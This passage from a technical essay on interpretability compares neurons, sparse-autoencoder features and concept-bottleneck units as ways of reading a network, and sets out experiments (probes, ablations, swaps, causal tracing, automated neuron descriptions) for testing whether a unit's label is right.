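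The researchers named the quotation-mark neuron only after training. Weight sparsity builds in conditions that make meanings easier to find, but it doesn't assign the meanings, so the names still need evidence. Some nodes in the quotation circuit had the same meaning throughout the training text, but others did not. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

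Among models of the same size, those with sparser weights were worse at predicting code. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect such models ever to match the best dense ones. They suggest instead training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small translators between the two at each layer. In a first test, they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark.

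### Concepts that change over time

So far, the models with built-in concepts have dealt with one image or record at a time. De Felice and colleagues, in their position paper on time series, propose extending the idea to models that follow a process, such as the engineer's model of equipment failure. They distinguish a concept that describes the present, such as overheating, from one whose future the model must predict, such as accumulated thermal stress. If U and Z are the model's variables for these and C^U and C^Z are the engineer's concepts, the model is semantically aligned when, given the measurements x up to time t,

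P(U(t) = C^U(t)) = 1 and P(Z(t+1) = C^Z(t+1)) = 1

The engineer can also restrict how the variables affect one another, for example by requiring that overheating never reduces stress. The proposed loss has three weighted terms, which measure errors in the final prediction, the current concepts and the concepts' predicted future values. Without the last term, a variable that starts out representing thermal stress could come to represent something else after a few steps.

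A correction then carries into later predictions. Suppose stress at the next hour is 0.9 times the present stress, plus 1 if the machine is overheating. With a stress of 2 and a false overheating alarm, the model predicts 2.8 for the next hour and 2.52 for the hour after, assuming no further alarm. If the engineer cancels the false alarm, both predictions immediately drop, to 1.8 and 1.62.

The paper proposes a design but reports no experiment with it. The definition requires a perfect match, but training can only reduce the error on labelled examples. The bird models had low error on their labels while using the wrong part of the bird. Labelling every hour would not prevent this kind of mistake if overheating always coincided with, say, the night shift.

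### Vocabulary, cost and scale

The main objection to building meaning in is that somebody has to know the right concepts in advance and pay for the labels. If the list of concepts is too short, the model either loses accuracy or bypasses the list. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) accepts that real lists are nearly always incomplete. For example, a model cannot reliably recognise reptiles if nobody thought to include scales. Having a language model suggest the concepts does not fully solve this, since the resulting label-free models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

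Espinosa Zarlenga proposes allowing some leakage and controlling its effects by training the model to do well when a user has set every concept to its true value. In our example, the model would have to tell crows from ravens even with "black wings" at exactly 1. It could no longer encode the difference in the exact value and would have to store it somewhere that a correction does not change, such as the vector in a concept embedding model. Corrections would then be safe, but a user reading the concepts still could not see why the model chose "raven". Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions, whether or not it has leakage. That is true, but a model without leakage at least cannot use information that its list leaves out.

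The objection that these models need too much labelling has become weaker. Language models can now propose concepts and label examples, and on the X-rays a bottleneck model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match an ordinary network, which offsets some of the labelling work. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested corrections at a larger scale, on the full test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The corrections improved accuracy, and a control with shuffled concept labels indicated that the gain depended on the units having the right names.

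For language models, the most direct evidence is Steerling-8B, a concept-based model released in 2026. According to the time-series paper by De Felice and colleagues, the model's developers report that it performs as well as language models trained on 2 to 16 times as much data. This is good evidence against the claim that built-in concepts must make a model weak. Measuring how much of the model's behaviour depends on its named concepts would still take audits like the one on the bird photographs.

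The case for building meaning in is strongest where a profession already makes decisions using a fixed list of concepts. Radiologists use the ten knee concepts when they grade arthritis, so little is missing from the list, and a doctor who corrects one knows what it should mean. The case is much weaker for a scientist who hopes a network will find a variable nobody has thought of, because that variable cannot be on the list. If the model uses such a variable anyway, it will be in the unnamed part of the model, where researchers have to look for it with probes, ablations and swaps.

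## Whether a network has natural units of its own

Researchers have to decide what a network's parts are before they can label them. Cammarata's essay treats neurons as the parts, sparse autoencoders use learned directions, and in swap experiments, any group of coordinates that passes the test counts. The choice could be a matter of convenience, as when geographers divide a country by county for one purpose and by river basin for another. But the network's computation might depend on one division more than on the others, in which case researchers who used a different division would keep finding units that mix several of the natural ones.

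### What the nonlinearity singles out

One can rotate the residual stream without changing the model's output, but one cannot do the same with the input to an MLP's nonlinearity. The nonlinearity therefore singles out the neurons' axes, which are called a privileged basis.

After the nonlinearity, a rotation is harmless again, because the next step only takes weighted sums. Suppose we rotate the activations h with a matrix Q:

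r = Q·h

If a layer's activations are rotated, the later layers can undo the rotation and then continue exactly as before. Researchers can therefore view the same activations along any axes without changing the network's behaviour, and check whether the neurons' axes are easier to interpret than others.

Other axes may be easier to interpret than the neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can look polysemantic even when a layer has enough dimensions for all its features. The features may be at right angles to one another but not line up with the neurons, as in the small network whose activations were its two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating the axes fixes that problem, but it can't give every feature its own axis when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

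Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, the neurons' outputs would still overlap in the residual stream. Each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds to the stream along its own vector, but the stream has 4,096 dimensions, which allows only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other. Most of the vectors must overlap, so a later neuron that reads one of them also picks up a little of many others. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) make the same point about learned features, even a perfect set of them. They still regard neurons as polysemantic. A hidden layer could therefore have natural units even if the stream has none.

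### Turning the axes

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that individual neurons in an image network were no more meaningful than random directions in the same layer. They collected the pictures that most activated a neuron, then did the same for random directions. Each collection seemed to have a common theme. They concluded that the meaning was in the layer's space as a whole and not in its individual neurons.

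Four years later, Bau and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Network Dissection*. They rotated the axes of one layer in stages, from the neurons' own axes to random ones, and at each stage used their overlap score to count the concepts that had a detector. Detectors disappeared as the axes rotated, although the rotated versions carried the same information and could classify pictures just as well.

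Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the two teams judged a direction. Suppose four neurons respond to dogs, printed text, wheels and grass respectively, each with an activation of 1, and every picture contains only one of these. A random direction might have weights of 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.5. Its value is 0.7 for dogs and 0.5 for text, so the pictures at the top of the list are all of dogs, and a person who looks only at those will see a dog detector. A high overlap score is harder to get, because every pixel of text in the regions above the cutoff lowers the score for "dog".

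Although neurons are better axes than random ones, other axes may be better still. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. In AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, the principal components gave a fuller account of the network than the neurons did and were easier for people to interpret. It is uncertain how far this applies to newer networks, because Cammarata made the last layer of InceptionV1 readable by changing only the architecture.

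The answer may also vary by feature. Experiments with toy models suggest that common, important features get their own neurons while rarer ones share neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used probes limited to a few neurons to look for both arrangements in real language models, and found clear examples of each.

### Two hundred neurons for one verb

Arora and colleagues measured how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. They used pairs such as "The secretaries near the cars" and "The secretary near the cars", in four sentence patterns. For each pattern, they used 300 pairs to choose the neurons and another 40 to test the choice. Their measure, m, is the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one.

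To estimate a neuron's contribution, they multiplied the difference in its activation between the two sentences by the slope of m with respect to that activation. For example, a neuron with activations of 1.2 and 0.2 and a slope of 0.5 contributes 0.5. The neurons with the largest contributions form the circuit C. The researchers then set everything outside the circuit to its average activation, or did the reverse, and calculated two scores:

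faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here M is the intact model, ∅ is the model with every unit set to its average, and "rest" is the model with only the circuit's units set to their averages. Suppose "have" leads "has" by 4 in the intact model, by 0.5 with every unit averaged, by 3.8 with only the units outside the circuit averaged, and by 0.7 with only the circuit averaged. Faithfulness is then 3.3/3.5, or 0.94, and completeness is 0.2/3.5, or 0.06. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name.

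About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both scores. The count treats the same neuron at two positions in the text as two units, so for a five-word phrase the researchers chose from more than two million units.

Earlier studies had reported that neurons did much worse than sparse autoencoder features, but they treated the coordinates of the MLP block's output as neurons. Circuits made of these coordinates had to be about 100 times larger. We would expect this if the neurons' own axes matter. A neuron adds its vector to all 4,096 coordinates of the stream, so keeping one neuron's contribution requires keeping thousands of coordinates.

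Learned features still had a small lead over neurons until Arora and colleagues changed how they estimated contributions. The older method averages the slope over several steps between the two activations, which is slow and can be noisy in deep models. The newer method, RelP, replaces each nonlinearity with a multiplier that is fixed for a given input. For example, SiLU turns 3 into 2.86, so RelP treats it as multiplication by 0.95. With RelP, circuits of neurons were as small and as faithful as circuits of learned features.

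Sorting the units by their slopes cannot fully explain why such a small set was so powerful. Sorting makes any set of units look better, even a random one, but Arora and colleagues sorted the output coordinates in the same way and needed 100 times as many.

The comparison, if anything, favored the sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder never reconstructs an activation vector exactly. When the leftover error contributed enough, the researchers included it in the circuit as one unit, even though it is a whole vector that no label describes.

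Small circuits can still be hard to read. When the researchers started from 1,000 neurons and also chose which connections to keep, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. On a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method found 257 neurons, from which they hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. When they suppressed the neurons for "Texas", the model named the capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron associated with state capitals made the model answer with the state instead. These experiments show that some neurons have readable and important roles, but they provide little evidence about the other 234, because the researchers chose the 23 for being readable.

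### From one verb to ordinary text

Predicting ordinary text is a much broader task than verb agreement, where a circuit only has to choose between two words. Tigges and colleagues measured how many neurons Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs for this broader task. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. For every token, the researchers kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%.

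Each layer also has a shared expert that works on every token, and the researchers left it untouched. In a reply on 28 November, inneratom-ai argued that this makes the model look sparser than it is. If we count the shared expert, the same procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9%. That share is still small, but larger than the 7.8% in the original result.

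inneratom-ai then applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models, 17 of them dense, meaning that every neuron works on every token. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the models grew much faster than the share fell, so the number of neurons needed for each token went up.

| Family | Model size (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
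|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The falling share fits the view that neurons are natural units, because it means that larger models concentrate more of their computation in a small part of each layer. But the rising number makes that computation harder to interpret. At one label a minute, a person would need more than two working years to label the 286,000 neurons involved in processing a single token.

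inneratom-ai also questions how selective expert neurons really are. Suppose the router sends one expert mostly computer code. A neuron in that expert will have its strongest activations on code whatever it detects, because it hardly ever receives anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the order in those models therefore comes from the sorting of the tokens. This may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

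### What learned features leave out

One clear advantage of neurons over learned features is that they reproduce the network's activations exactly. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces a layer's activations, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The best result Bushnaq knew of was about a tenth, for an autoencoder with 16 million features that OpenAI had trained on GPT-4. These figures are for one autoencoder at one layer, and tracing a circuit of features requires several autoencoders.

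Researchers often report the share of the loss recovered, which makes the autoencoder look better. In an example from the replies to Bushnaq, a model has a loss of 2 normally, 3 with the autoencoder inserted, and 13 with the layer's activations set to zero. The autoencoder recovers 10 of the 11 points, or 91%, even though a rise in loss from 2 to 3 is very large for a language model. The score is high only because setting the whole layer to zero raises the loss so much.

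Bushnaq's scale also makes the 2.9% rise in loss from Tigges and colleagues look less trivial. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of training compute lowers a model's loss by 3%. A 2.9% rise is then equivalent to losing about half the training compute. Cutting compute to a tenth or a hundredth would raise the loss by about 11% or 22%. On this assumption, the neurons lose far less than the autoencoders did, even though Tigges and colleagues removed neurons from every layer at once. However, the models differ, and Bushnaq's estimate is two years older.

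Exact reconstruction proves little without sparsity, because the network's own coordinates always reconstruct its activations exactly. Bushnaq also makes this point and doubts that a good reconstruction would show that the features are real. In a reply, Neel Nanda accepted that autoencoders lose a lot of effective compute but guessed that they could still be useful. He suggested judging them by what researchers can do with them.

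Learned features also depend on how many features researchers allow the autoencoder to have, which they choose after the network has been trained. A small autoencoder might learn one feature for baseball, while a larger one might learn separate features for players, scores and stadiums. Researchers call this feature splitting. In another effect, called absorption, a specific feature such as "French baseball" stops the general baseball feature from activating. Because of these effects, two autoencoders can divide the same activations in different ways. If both reconstruct the activations equally well, nothing in the network shows which division is right.

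Neurons can also split, as the car neuron did in the larger versions of InceptionV1 that Cammarata trained. But those versions are different networks, and each actually computes with the neurons it has. Autoencoders can find different numbers of features in the same network.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many of the features that transcoders learn are "neurons in disguise". A transcoder's features can point in any direction, so if they often align with the neurons' own axes, that is good evidence that those axes matter.

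### From sparsity to meaning

A layer can be sparse without having learned anything. In a ReLU layer with random weights, about half of the weighted sums are negative for any input, so about half of the neurons output zero before training starts. A trained layer can also be sparse because many of its neurons never activate. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in some layers of OPT, a 66-billion-weight model, more than 70% of the neurons never became active on a large and varied collection of texts. These inactive neurons make the layer sparser, but they do not make the others easier to interpret.

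Counting zeros no longer works as a measure of sparsity for most current models, as Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*. A gated neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, so researchers must choose how weak an activation has to be to ignore. A modern model's sparsity therefore depends on how much loss researchers will accept, so inneratom-ai set the same limit for every model.

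Researchers can test whether sparsity makes neurons easier to interpret by varying how sparse a network is. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model in which only the most active neurons in a layer pass on their activations. This model scored 0.87 on an automated test of how well 100 neurons could be interpreted, where guessing would score 0.50. A much narrower dense model scored 0.57, and a dense model of the same width as the sparse one scored 0.67, so most of the improvement over the narrower model came from sparsity. People who examined 20 of the sparse model's neurons found a recognisable concept for each, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. This is good evidence that forcing a network to be sparse during training helps. It is weaker evidence that deleting a dense model's weak activations after training would help, because that model learned with all its neurons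 available.

For such a model, we need to know whether activations are sparser along the neurons' axes than along other axes. If one neuron in a group of four has an activation of 10 and the others are at zero, keeping the largest value preserves the whole vector. Along suitably rotated axes, the same vector is (5, 5, 5, 5), and keeping one value preserves only a quarter of its squared length. Random axes can do better in larger layers. After a random rotation, the coordinates of 4,096 activations would roughly follow a bell curve, and the largest 7.8% of them would still hold about 38% of the squared length. A figure such as 7.8% therefore needs a comparison with random directions. Tigges and colleagues include baselines of this kind in their work on neurons' modes. If random directions also had only one or two modes each, having so few modes would not distinguish neurons from other directions.

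Researchers could settle much of this by repeating Bau's rotation test on a language model and counting the units it needs. They would rotate the axes of the hidden activations in stages. At each stage, they would keep only the largest coordinates for each token, rotate back, run the rest of the model, and record how many coordinates are needed to keep the loss within 2.9% of its original value. If that number rises as soon as the axes turn, the neurons' axes are special, but if it stays level, Szegedy and colleagues were right that any axes will do.

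Random axes are easy to beat, so the test should also include learned ones. One could be a rotation fitted to need as few units as possible, and another a sparse autoencoder whose error counts as a loss instead of as one uncounted unit. People would then label units from every set without knowing which set they came from. If a learned set needed fewer units than the neurons and its labels were at least as accurate, the case for directions would be much stronger than the case for neurons.

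The whole procedure should then be repeated on a network with random weights. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. Any advantage the neurons have in an untrained network must come from the nonlinearity, so only the additional advantage they have in the trained network could be due to learning.

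Other proposals do not start from a fixed set of axes. *Francisco Ferreira da Silva's Shortform* describes a method, developed by Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim, that pushes a model's activations in a candidate direction and appears to distinguish directions that carry features from those that do not. The same test could be applied to a neuron's output vector and to a learned or random direction. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) suggests looking for parts that training preserves or removes as a whole. Such a part could be a single neuron in one place and a group of many in another, so a network might have natural units of more than one kind.

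## What shows that a label is right

Whichever units researchers choose, they have to show that the labels are right. A neuron labelled "Colorado" may also respond to many other things, or it may respond to Colorado without affecting anything the model writes. The label may also fit only the texts that researchers checked. Different experiments reveal these mistakes, so a label can pass one and fail another.

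### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science and turns each into an experiment. A set of activations represents a property of the input if the activations carry information about the property, the model uses that information to do its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition, and accepts that a unit may meet them only partly.

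A probe can test the first condition, because its average error sets a lower limit on how much information the activations carry:

information ≥ H(Z) − average loss of the probe

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z before anyone looks at the activations. If half of all sentences have a plural subject, H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe then predicts whether the subject is plural with an average loss of 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about it. A probe that predicts poorly shows very little, since a better one might find more.

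The neuron h3, which we added to the exclusive-or network with an outgoing weight of 0, carries complete information about the first input but fails the second condition. Harding proposes testing this condition in a real model by changing the activations so that probes for the property become less certain while probes for all other properties give the same answers. If the output gets worse, the model was using the information.

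Keeping the other properties fixed is the hard part. In Harding's example, BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". Suppose researchers erase the information about which nouns are plural, and BERT no longer prefers "waves" to "wave". They may also have scrambled the information about which noun goes with the verb, which could remove the preference by itself. Some properties cannot be kept fixed even in principle. For example, changing a text's setting from Colorado to Ohio also changes its time zone.

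For the third condition, Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone attributes the error to BERT representing "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, one shifts the activations towards "noun" and changes nothing else. The explanation passes if BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical.

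Unless some activations can count as mistakes, a label can be stretched to cover any exception. Suppose our Colorado neuron is active in a text about Denver, a small town in Pennsylvania, and the model then describes the town's view of the Rocky Mountains. If the neuron stands for Colorado, its activation is a mistake, and suppressing it should improve the text. But the activation is correct if the neuron stands for "Colorado, or anywhere called Denver". *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same idea to the network that compares pairs of objects. If the objects are faces and the network treats two different expressions as the same, it is natural to say that part of the network misrepresents them, which may help explain a wrong answer.

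*Representation in large language models* (2025) sets conditions much like Harding's first two but rejects the third. It argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, so a test for representation need not include the possibility of error. This is a fair point about explanation, since misrepresenting "waltzes" as a verb explains BERT's answer only if we also know how BERT uses parts of speech. But the third condition is still useful for checking labels, because it requires researchers to decide in advance which activations would count as mistakes.

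The same paper objects that, under Harding's conditions, a unit could count as representing something in one task but not in another. This may be an advantage for someone checking a label. The "Spanish" direction in Sonnet 4.5 affected which author the model named but not the language it wrote in, so testing the label on only one of these tasks would have misled us about the other.

### Precision and recall

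Most tests of labels concern only the first condition, and even here the result depends on which activations one counts. Suppose that we check our invented Colorado neuron on 100,000 passages, 500 of which are about Colorado:

| Neuron's activation | Passages about Colorado | Other passages |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95 | 5 |
| Moderate | 60 | 240 |
| Weak | 45 | 1,555 |
| None | 300 | 97,700 |

Precision is the share of the activating passages that fit the label. Recall is the share of the passages fitting the label that activate the neuron.

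| Activations counted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Strong only | 95/100 = 95% | 95/500 = 19% |
| Strong and moderate | 155/400 = 39% | 155/500 = 31% |
| All | 200/2,000 = 10% | 200/500 = 40% |

A researcher who reads 20 of the strongly activating passages will find that roughly 19 are about Colorado. Nothing in those passages suggests that 90% of all activating passages are about something else, or that the neuron is inactive for most texts about Colorado.

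Low recall may be harmless if other neurons respond to the remaining Colorado texts, but low precision is harmless only if the weaker activations have little effect. Suppose the average activation is 10 for strong cases, 5 for moderate ones and 1 for weak ones. The activations then total 4,100, and Colorado passages account for 1,295 of that, or 32%. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the stream, so about two thirds of what it adds would be in texts about other subjects.

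In the scoring method that Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, GPT-4 describes a neuron after seeing five of the 64-token passages that most strongly activate it. GPT-4 then uses the description to predict the neuron's activation on every token in new passages, not just those that strongly activate it. The score measures how well these predictions correlate with the real activations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL scored at least 0.8.

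*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) notes that this kind of scoring relies on the simulating model's ability to predict activations, so a correct label may score badly if the model applies it poorly. The research group EleutherAI points out that a label can also score well when it is too broad. The simulator can mark the word "stop" in every context and still achieve a high correlation, even if the unit responds to "stop" only in some of them. EleutherAI also tried detection, in which a language model only has to decide whether a whole passage activates the unit. This is easier and cheaper, so researchers can test many more passages, but it does not check which word in the passage caused the activation.

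Also in 2023, Huang and colleagues applied a much stricter standard to GPT-4's descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They took each description to mean that the neuron activates on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. They also tested whether the neuron passes the concept on to the rest of the model. The descriptions had high error rates, but few useful labels would meet the "all and only" standard exactly. The more damaging result is that even for the most confident descriptions, the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

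### One coordinate in four collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues gave an early warning about relying on strongly activating passages in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They looked at the sentences that most activated a unit they called neuron 221. Among questions from Quora, these sentences were about the meanings of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with dates. In novels, they described characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have had a convincing label that failed on the other two.

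To find out how common this was, two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets had activated a neuron or a random direction and which had been drawn at random from the collection. Both people found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of the randomly drawn sets. The patterns therefore came from something in the model, but they were no more common for neurons than for random directions. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections.

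Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and that similar sentences lie close together within it. If so, the sentences furthest along any direction will usually be neighbours and have something in common, even if the direction itself has no meaning. Some directions did have a meaning that carried over between collections. The researchers tested pairs of a word and a neuron to see whether the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. It did for about 27% of the pairs in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia passages. About 6% showed the same trend in both, roughly twice as many as we would expect if the trends in the two collections were unrelated.

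The result is weaker evidence against neurons than it seems. The units in this study were the 768 coordinates of BERT's final output vector, not the hidden neurons of an MLP block. Such coordinates have no nonlinearity of their own, so we would expect them to do no better than random directions. The warning about datasets still applies to any unit, including hidden neurons and learned features.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) also points out that the neurons found for a concept, such as the "for loop" in computer code, can depend on which inputs researchers choose and on the rule they use to turn the resulting activations into one statement per neuron. An average activation of 5 in loops is not enough to call a neuron a loop neuron, because it may have the same average in all code, or at the start of every line. The paper therefore measures how each neuron normally behaves on ordinary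 code, separately for each kind of position.

### Baselines from random labels and random weights

A probe's accuracy also needs a baseline. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed one called a control task. Researchers give each word a random tag, so that "cat" might always be 3 and "run" always 7, and train the same kind of probe to predict the tags. If a probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy and random tags with 93%, it is probably powerful enough to memorise each word's tag, and its success with parts of speech shows little about how the model organises language. If it predicts only 70% of the random tags, the 97% is more informative.

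Control tasks address the problem of probes that are too powerful, but they don't show whether the model uses the information a probe finds. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) studied models in settings where a linguistic property could not help with the task, and probes could still recover the property reliably. In an artificial test, models even encoded random noise.

An untrained network is a useful baseline for sparse autoencoders. In 2025, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, then had a language model label the features and score the labels. The scores were similar to those for trained transformers, because a random transformer still passes on information about its input. The vector for "cat" differs from the vector for "run" even if the weights are random, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for "cat", and the label "the word cat" will be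 accurate.

Such a label is true, but it does not describe anything the network learned. A high average score therefore cannot show that a sparse autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses. Labels for more abstract features, such as one for irony that responds to many wordings, are much harder to explain in this way. A fair comparison would report the scores for abstract features separately, alongside those from a random network.

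### How well the 2026 descriptions predict activations

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions that software agents had written after experimenting on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A language model given only the description of a neuron could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. This is impressive for an automatic method, but random text is an easy comparison.

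Our invented neuron shows how easy this test can be. Suppose the test uses 100 strongly activating passages and 100 random ones, and the judge answers "active" whenever a passage is about Colorado. The judge will be right about 95 of the activating passages and nearly all of the random ones, an accuracy of about 97%, even though the neuron is active mostly in passages about other things. A broader label, such as "places in the American West", might do just as well, because few random passages are about Utah or Wyoming. Replacing the random passages with passages about neighbouring states would show which label is better.

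The second test was a simulation. Ablating a neuron makes the model worse at predicting text, and the researchers measured how much of this damage they could undo by replacing the neuron's activations with ones predicted from its description. In the range where activations are strong, the simulation undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. Its share of all the damage can be lower. For example, if ablation raises the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that can be undone, a score of 73% means undoing 0.0058, or 58% of all the damage.

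This test is better than a correlation because it gives more weight to the activations that matter to the model's predictions. Its result still needs to be compared with that of a cruder guess. If a neuron's strong activations are all between 8 and 12, replacing each with 10 might undo most of the damage without any description. The test also leaves out the weaker activations. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the highest or lowest 3%, so the omission may not matter much for the model's average performance, but it could matter when someone wants to predict an unusual case.

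In the third test, the researchers used the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions are not just summaries of a few passages. But it tests only whether the labelled subject activates the neuron, not what else does. Someone who believed that neuron 221 stood for the meanings of songs could probably have activated it very strongly by writing a question about a song, but would still have been wrong about what activates it in Wikipedia text.

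All three tests check what a description predicts about the neuron's activation. Even the simulation, which measures the effect on the model's predictions, doesn't check whether that effect matches what the label would lead us to expect. This match needs a separate test because a description can omit what a neuron does to the output. For example, the automatic description of the "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct doesn't mention the word the neuron promotes.

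### Switching units off and on

One might expect the neurons with the clearest labels to matter most. In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues tested this in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. For each unit in an image classifier, they compared its average activation for its favourite class of image with its average for all other classes:

selectivity = (favourite − others) / (favourite + others)

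A unit whose activation averages 9 for the class that activates it most and 1 for the other classes has a selectivity of 0.8, which is the difference divided by the sum. Ablating selective units reduced the network's accuracy no more than ablating the others. This suggested that researchers had been studying the units that were easiest to label rather than those that contributed most to its accuracy.

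This is partly because they measured overall accuracy. If a classifier has 1,000 classes and loses all ability to recognise one of them, its accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. A unit could therefore be essential for recognising ski resorts but have little effect on overall accuracy. Other units may also compensate for the ablated one.

In 2020, David Bau and colleagues measured how removing units from a scene classifier affected its accuracy on single classes. As Feucht and Bau describe, the team first matched the units to visual concepts, using a separate model to mark where each concept appeared in the pictures. They then removed the few units that mattered most for a particular kind of scene, which for ski resorts included detectors for snow and mountains. Removing these units greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy on ski resorts and had little effect on other scenes.

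They also worked with a network that generates pictures. They could remove objects by switching units off and add doors by switching door units on. The new doors appeared on buildings and hardly ever in the sky. The label "door" therefore passed a demanding test of the units' effects, but it was incomplete because later layers determined whether a door would appear. These experiments are good evidence for labels in image networks of that time. They do not show that most units have such clear effects, since the researchers chose units that already matched a concept.

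### Facts edited in the wrong place

Changing a unit and getting the expected result may not show what the unit stores. In causal tracing, researchers give a language model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and add noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" until the model no longer answers "Seattle". They then restore the original activations one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings back the answer, they take this as a sign that the layer holds or retrieves the fact.

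If this is right, that layer should also be the best place to edit the fact. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) and found that the tracing result for a fact was almost useless for choosing where to edit it. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little.

A successful edit at one layer does not prove that tracing was wrong to locate the fact in another, because the edit may only override the answer. Suppose an early layer adds 4 to the score of "Seattle", and an editor changes a later layer so that it adds 10 to the score of "Portland". The model will now answer "Portland", even though the early layer still adds 4 to the score of "Seattle".

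In 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They used a set of cybersecurity questions to compare models' neurons before and after this training. Most methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A changed answer is therefore not enough to support a label such as "the unit that stores this fact".

### A direction that passes for the wrong reason

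Swapping a unit's value between inputs is a more precise test than ablation, but it can also mislead when the unit is a direction that an optimiser has chosen. Makelov and colleagues described the problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). The idea came from one of them, Neel Nanda, and a made-up network with three hidden units shows how it works. The input x is 1 or −1, and

a = x, b = 0, c = x

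y = 2·b + c

The output always equals x, and only c is responsible. Unit a carries the same information, but its outgoing weight is 0. Unit b could affect the output but is 0 for every input. Swapping either a or b alone does not change the output.

The direction that gives a and b equal weight passes every swap, although it does nothing in the network's normal operation. We take x = 1 as the base, so that (a, b, c) is (1, 0, 1), and x = −1 as the source, which gives (−1, 0, −1). Replacing the base's value along this direction with the source's lowers a from 1 to 0 and b from 0 to −1. The output becomes −2 + 1 = −1, as we would expect if the direction stored x. The output also matches the source's x for every other pair of inputs. The direction gets its information from a, which later computation ignores, and changes the output through b, which is normally inactive.

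A search by gradient descent can easily find such a direction, because it optimizes for the swap's success. One possible check is to remove the part of the direction that has no effect on later computation and repeat the swap. In our example this leaves only b, and the effect disappears.

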